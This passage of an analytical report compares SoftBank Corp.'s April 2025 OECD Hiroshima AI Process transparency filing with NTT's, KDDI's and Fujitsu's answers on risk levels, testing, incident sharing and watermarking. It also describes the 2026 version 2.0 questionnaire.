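In question 5b, the OECD asks whether the organisation uses labelling, watermarking or similar mechanisms. SoftBank Corp. replies that it researches them and is "pursuing optimal approaches". Under question 6b, it adds that it is "still in the research and development stage" and works with various companies and academic institutions, none of which it names. The answer to 5b in April 2025 was therefore no, although the company does not say so explicitly.

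One of SoftBank Corp.'s research projects could give a different impression. Under question 6a, the company lists fingerprinting technology "to claim the ownership of our models". Wataoka describes work on fingerprints for model merging, which combines the weights of several models into a new one. In a common form of fingerprinting, a developer trains a model to give an odd, specific reply to a secret prompt. If the developer later suspects that a rival's product contains its model, it enters the prompt and checks for that reply.

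Such a test identifies a model, and it only works if the developer can question that model. It can't help someone check a suspicious news article or photograph, because the model's ordinary output doesn't contain the secret reply. A watermark is in the content itself, so a person with the right detector can check a file without access to the model that made it. Fingerprinting protects the developer's property, but action 7 of the Code is meant to protect the people who see AI-generated material.

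SoftBank Corp.'s current governance page doesn't mention labelling or watermarking. Neither does *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開* (Hayashi, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia about a free trial service that SB Intuitions launched on 13 October 2026. The service offers six Sarashina3 models for tasks such as conversation, document search and translation. One of them, Sarashina3 guard, checks whether input text is safe, not whether an AI wrote it. A governance overview and a short launch article could easily leave out a watermark, so they are weak evidence on whether the company has deployed one.

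### Repetition in the last two sections

The answers on research (section 6) and social benefit (section 7) contain less information than their length suggests. SoftBank Corp. uses the same paragraph about its AI Ethics Committee in four of the eight answers, and it repeats material on decentralised data centres and employee training. Its reply on reducing the risks of AI (6d) is almost identical to its reply on increasing the benefits (7a). Question 7b is about helping users and the public to understand AI, but the company repeats its description of courses and newsletters for its own staff.

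The answers include a few new facts among the repetitions. SoftBank Corp. presented research on bias in language models at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It provides AI services to local governments for regional problems, and says it collaborates with over 1,000 non-profit organisations as part of its social responsibility work. Question 7d is about collaborations on AI, but the company doesn't say how many of these involve AI.

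## Comparing the report with those of NTT, KDDI and Fujitsu

NTT and KDDI compete with SoftBank Corp. in telecommunications, and Fujitsu sells IT systems and services mainly to companies and public bodies. All three filed within a week of SoftBank Corp. in April 2025. They are also large Japanese companies that had to answer in English, so comparing SoftBank Corp. with them is fairer than comparing it with OpenAI or Microsoft. Even so, two reports may differ because the companies interpreted a question differently, as well as because their practices differ.

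### Why the reports are hard to compare

Ema and colleagues asked all 19 first-round filers for interviews, and 11 agreed: the seven Japanese companies, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers interviewed each company online for 30 to 45 minutes in April and May 2025. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke as individuals, not for their companies. On 3 June most of them met officials and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss the findings.

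Many interviewees said that the intent of some questions was unclear and that they didn't know how much detail to give. Some couldn't tell whether the OECD wanted information about particular models or about company-wide policy. Others, whose companies both develop and use AI, were unsure which role to answer for. SoftBank Corp. has both roles, so confusion could plausibly explain some of its mismatched answers, such as the one on training data. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't confirm this for any one company.

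The filers also wrote for different readers. Ema and colleagues identify five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and a company's own staff. SoftBank Corp. doesn't name its audience in the filing, but its representative Shinichi Kudo described the company's aims at a public event in November 2025. According to Tokyo College's record of the event, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Kudo said the company took part because the HAIP directly addresses the problem of AI transparency, and because it wanted to spread understanding of safety both inside and outside the company. The filing's frequent descriptions of staff courses and newsletters fit the aim of reaching people inside the company.

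Because the reports differ so much in length, some interviewees suggested a limit. One participant said that broad participation was important, but that some consistency in the level of detail might be needed to keep the framework credible. But some participants objected strongly when the researchers showed the June meeting a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. One worry is that crude scores would discourage companies from filing, and another is that companies that did file would write to improve their scores, making the reports less informative. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first round, adds that a ranking could penalise honesty. SoftBank Corp.'s plain statement that it has no reward programme is the kind of answer that would lose points, while a vague reply might not.

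Bogen and colleagues point out that when reports are hard to compare, a company with strong practices gains little from reporting them, because readers can't distinguish it from weaker rivals. Companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps. The filers who objected to rankings therefore had a self-interested reason to do so, though their argument about honesty still seems right. Comparing individual answers avoids most of the harm of rankings, because readers can see the context that a total score would hide.

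The companies also drafted their reports in different ways. At the November event, Koichi Takagi, who coordinated KDDI's report, said KDDI had replaced "your organization" in each question with its own name and used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to produce first drafts. He said this worked well because filers mostly have to rearrange information they have already published. KDDI then reviewed and adjusted the drafts internally. Fujitsu's coordinator, Momoko Hosono, described gathering material from research, ethics, quality and security departments and from overseas offices.

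KDDI's method doesn't make its answers wrong, and its many links let readers check the answers against its sources. But a draft built from public documents can't add much to them, and a chatbot will write a fluent answer even when there is little to report. Some of the difference in detail between KDDI's and Fujitsu's reports may come from how the companies collected their answers.

### The four reports side by side

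NTT has revised its report since filing it. The table below uses NTT's current page, which is still dated April 2025. The original, NTT (2025), is a 12-page PDF with different answers on risk metrics, risks across the life of a system, secure testing and information sharing. Of the six answers in the table, only the one on incident sharing has changed in substance. NTT originally described sharing incident cases within its own group. It now says it shares information with government, industry, academia and other AI providers "as appropriate".

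NTT also revised its answer on secure testing. Question 2c is about when testing takes place in secure environments, but NTT first described how it checks the accuracy of its document search. In the revised answer, NTT says that it runs tests in an environment separate from the commercial one. NTT had joined discussions on the framework in 2024, so even a company that knew the form well could misunderstand a question. SoftBank Corp. could presumably have corrected its answer on training data in the same way.

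| Question | SoftBank Corp. | NTT | KDDI | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels (1a) | Four: Prohibited, High, Mid, Low | Three: unacceptable, high, limited | Sorts risks by use case; names no levels | Sorts risks by European ethics guidelines; names no levels |
| Testing before release (1c) | Quality assurance for commercial services; red-teaming for some projects | Seeks outside red-teaming for public language models; internal checks for other systems | Checklist, followed by internal auditors' interviews | Scanner covering more than 7,700 vulnerabilities; automatic guardrail |
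| Rewards for reporting flaws (1e) | None | None | None | Doesn't say |
| Sources of training data (3d) | Points to evaluation data instead | Not public | Provides data "only when necessary" | Tells customers, under contract |
| Incident sharing (4e, 4f) | Reports no incidents; plans to announce significant ones | Government, industry, academia and other AI providers, "as appropriate" | Public institutions and industry associations | Authorities "as necessary"; some information on its website |
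| Labelling or watermarking (5b) | Researching | Text services only; leaves notices to service agreements | Researching; not deployed | Not in use; researching |

SoftBank Corp.'s lack of a reward programme looks less unusual when compared with the other companies' reports. NTT accepts that rewards could help find flaws in large consumer services but has not introduced them. Fujitsu welcomes reports from outside security researchers but does not answer the part about incentives.

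### How the four companies test

In the four companies' answers on testing, only NTT promises an outside check on language models. For models that the general public uses, it says "we seek third-party red team testing". For systems that answer from an organisation's own documents, it relies on internal teams. An outside tester has less reason than SoftBank Corp.'s own safety team to overlook a weakness. However, "seek" could mean that NTT always gets such a test or only that it tries to, and it names no tester and gives no results.

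KDDI's reply to question 1c hardly describes a test. Its internal auditors interview project teams about the answers they gave on a checklist during planning. This can catch a badly designed project, but the question is about whether a finished model is fit to leave development, and nobody can establish that from a planning document. KDDI gets closer under question 2b, where it says the checklist includes examples of test methods for each item, but it doesn't say what those methods are or whether teams have to use them.

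Fujitsu gives the most specific figure. Its scanner, developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel, automatically checks language models for more than 7,700 vulnerabilities. A companion tool, the guardrail, blocks attacks while a system is running. Fujitsu links to a December 2024 press release, so an outsider can confirm that it announced the technology. But the 7,700 figure only describes the size of the test. Fujitsu doesn't say how often its models fail it, which of its products must go through the scanner, or what result would stop a release.

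SoftBank Corp. gives no such figure, but it explains better than the others what happens after a bad result. It describes a cycle of retraining the model and testing it again. NTT responds by warning users about the system's behaviour and restricting it. Fujitsu says that its risk assessments lead to action plans, and its main example is a tool for checking fairness.

None of the four reports mentions weapons or self-copying models, which are on the G7's list of dangers to test for. Bogen and colleagues similarly found that telecoms operators and IT services firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and engaged little with the risks of the most advanced models. The OECD reports that developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, but none of these four companies describes one. This omission may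 be reasonable for a small Japanese language model, but it would be more convincing if a company explained why the risk was low.

### Where SoftBank Corp. discloses more

SoftBank Corp. says more than the other three about how staff rate risk. NTT names its risk levels and bases their definitions on the EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines, as SoftBank Corp. partly does, but it doesn't mention criteria such as the number of users or revenue. KDDI and Fujitsu cite outside frameworks but name no levels, so a reader can't tell which of their projects would get a stricter review. None of the four gives the thresholds an outsider would need to reproduce a rating.

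The difference is larger for public documentation. SoftBank Corp. is the only one of the four to say that it publishes model cards, and readers can look up the Sarashina models' weaknesses in their cards. NTT reports test results to the customers of its document-based systems. KDDI's answer is about terms of use, which cover what a customer may do with a service and generally contain little about how well the model works.

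Fujitsu lists more disclosures than the other three companies, but it makes them only to its customers, so researchers, journalists and the public can't see them. Depending on what a customer requires, Fujitsu describes the training data, the model's performance, known vulnerabilities and possible ethical problems, and names the person responsible for the system. According to the OECD's summary, companies that sell to other businesses commonly disclose information this way, while consumer-facing companies more often publish model cards. A bank that buys a system from Fujitsu may learn more about it than a reader of SoftBank Corp.'s model cards could learn about SoftBank's models.

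SoftBank Corp. is also the only one of the four companies to say that it has had no AI incidents. The statement is weak because SoftBank doesn't define an incident, but the others give neither a number nor a definition. NTT says that it records incidents and analyses their causes, but not whether any involved AI. KDDI uses the same channels for every kind of incident. Fujitsu describes the widest practice. It reports to authorities when necessary, publishes some information on its website and discloses vulnerabilities in its products under an established policy.

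### Where it discloses less

SoftBank Corp. is less precise about security than the other three companies. NTT, KDDI and Fujitsu each say that they review security measures at least once a year, while SoftBank Corp. says "regularly". KDDI also cites its ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which SoftBank Corp. holds too but left out of its report. Fujitsu explains that its staff compare new vulnerabilities with a database of the company's systems, identify what needs fixing and track each repair with a ticket. SoftBank Corp. could have given this sort of detail without helping an attacker.

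Three comparable companies published their review schedules, which suggests that SoftBank Corp. did not leave out its own for reasons of confidentiality. The omissions in its report don't show that its security is weaker.

KDDI names ELYZA, the subsidiary that develops its AI models, and says which practices belong to that company, whereas SoftBank Corp. never names SB Intuitions in its answers. ELYZA automatically removes offensive, discriminatory and sexual content from its data, and people then remove other harmful material using a published list of hazards. ELYZA also signs licensing agreements and obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone. SoftBank Corp. offers only a general pledge on copyright.

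NTT also goes further here. It uses blacklists and manual checks to exclude material from sites associated with piracy, and it tests for bias by changing details such as gender, age or race in the input to see whether the output changes. Outsiders could repeat the bias test on any NTT model open to the public, but the exclusion is harder to check because NTT doesn't publish its training data.

Under question 2g, NTT says that it builds on existing foundation models and does no further training on them, but elsewhere in its report it describes filtering training data and researching small Japanese language models. These statements are compatible if the first is only about other developers' models. NTT doesn't say whether it is, so its reply on protecting model weights may not cover the models it trains itself.

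None of the four companies lists its training data sources. KDDI excludes trade secrets and privacy-related information from what it provides, and Fujitsu discloses information only to customers. NTT says that the information is not public, which is an unfavourable answer but a clear one, whereas SoftBank Corp.'s reply about evaluation data could give the impression that it discloses something about training.

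The answers on watermarking differ in the same way. None of the four companies reports a working watermark or content label. The OECD found limited adoption among the first 20 filers, with larger firms running pilots. Fujitsu says it isn't using these mechanisms, and KDDI says it hasn't deployed its research. SoftBank Corp. mentions only its research and doesn't say whether it has deployed it.

NTT's language model services produce only text. NTT says that a notice in the text could affect the user's experience, so it deals with notices in its service agreements instead. These agreements bind the customer but don't help other people who later read the text elsewhere.

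The research projects also have different aims. KDDI is studying image watermarks that would identify a picture's source, which is close to what action 7 of the Code calls for. Fujitsu leads work on a platform for detecting disinformation and gathering evidence about it. The platform could help someone judge a suspicious video, but it would not mark the output of Fujitsu's own systems.

### The second round in 2026

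The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) says the new form is meant to be simpler, especially for small companies, and to cover newer technology such as AI agents. Filers now state whether they develop models, build applications or put AI systems into use, and the form indicates which questions suit each role. This change addresses one of the main complaints in the Tokyo interviews, and would also require SoftBank Corp. to say whether it was answering as a model developer.

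The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, although many have lettered follow-ups. Tick boxes replace much of the free text. On the six subjects in the table, the changes are:

- **Risk levels.** Filers can tick a box for extra safeguards at dangerous levels of capability, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the examples. A follow-up covers how they decide that a risk is "unreasonable".
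- **Testing.** Internal and independent red-teaming have separate boxes. Filers also describe who can approve a release and on what evidence.
- **Rewards.** The options include paid rewards and legal protection for people who report flaws. A company with no programme has to choose "Not applicable", which is less clear than SoftBank Corp.'s answer in 2025.
- **Training data.** Filers tick the ways in which they provide information, such as public documents or confidential sharing, and add links to anything public.
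- **Incidents.** A grid shows which groups have access to reporting channels, and whether they have it always or only when relevant.
- **Watermarking.** Filers first choose yes, no or not applicable. A company that was only doing research could no longer leave the answer open.

The new form will make reports easier to compare, but a tick is still only the company's own claim. A company that ticks "independent third-party red teaming" doesn't have to name the tester or publish the results. Similarly, a company could tick "Public documentation" for the training data question and link to a page with as little detail as the Sarashina model card. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions, and readers will be able to use the open follow-up answers to judge whether there is much behind a tick.

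More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new questionnaire. The OECD's list of pledges includes KDDI, Fujitsu, NEC, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and "Softbank", but not NTT. "Softbank" is most likely SoftBank Corp., which filed in 2025, but the OECD doesn't specify the company. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but asked organisations that wanted to be part of its next analysis to submit theirs by 1 September 2026.

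NTT, KDDI, Fujitsu, NEC and Rakuten had all filed new reports by 30 November 2026, although NTT was not on the pledge list. The OECD dates all five reports 2 October 2026. Of the seven Japanese companies from the first round, only SoftBank Corp. and Preferred Networks had no new report. More than half of the organisations on the pledge list also had none, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI.

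The OECD gives no reason for SoftBank Corp.'s absence from the new entries. The company can still file after missing the September date, so its absence is not evidence that it has withdrawn. Its April 2025 report was still on the site after more than 19 months, although the OECD's rules allow the removal of a company that hasn't filed a new report for more than a year. The four-way comparison is therefore valid only for the first round. For current practice, the better sources are the 2026 reports for NTT, KDDI and Fujitsu, and SoftBank Corp.'s own governance page for what it has changed since its 2025 report.
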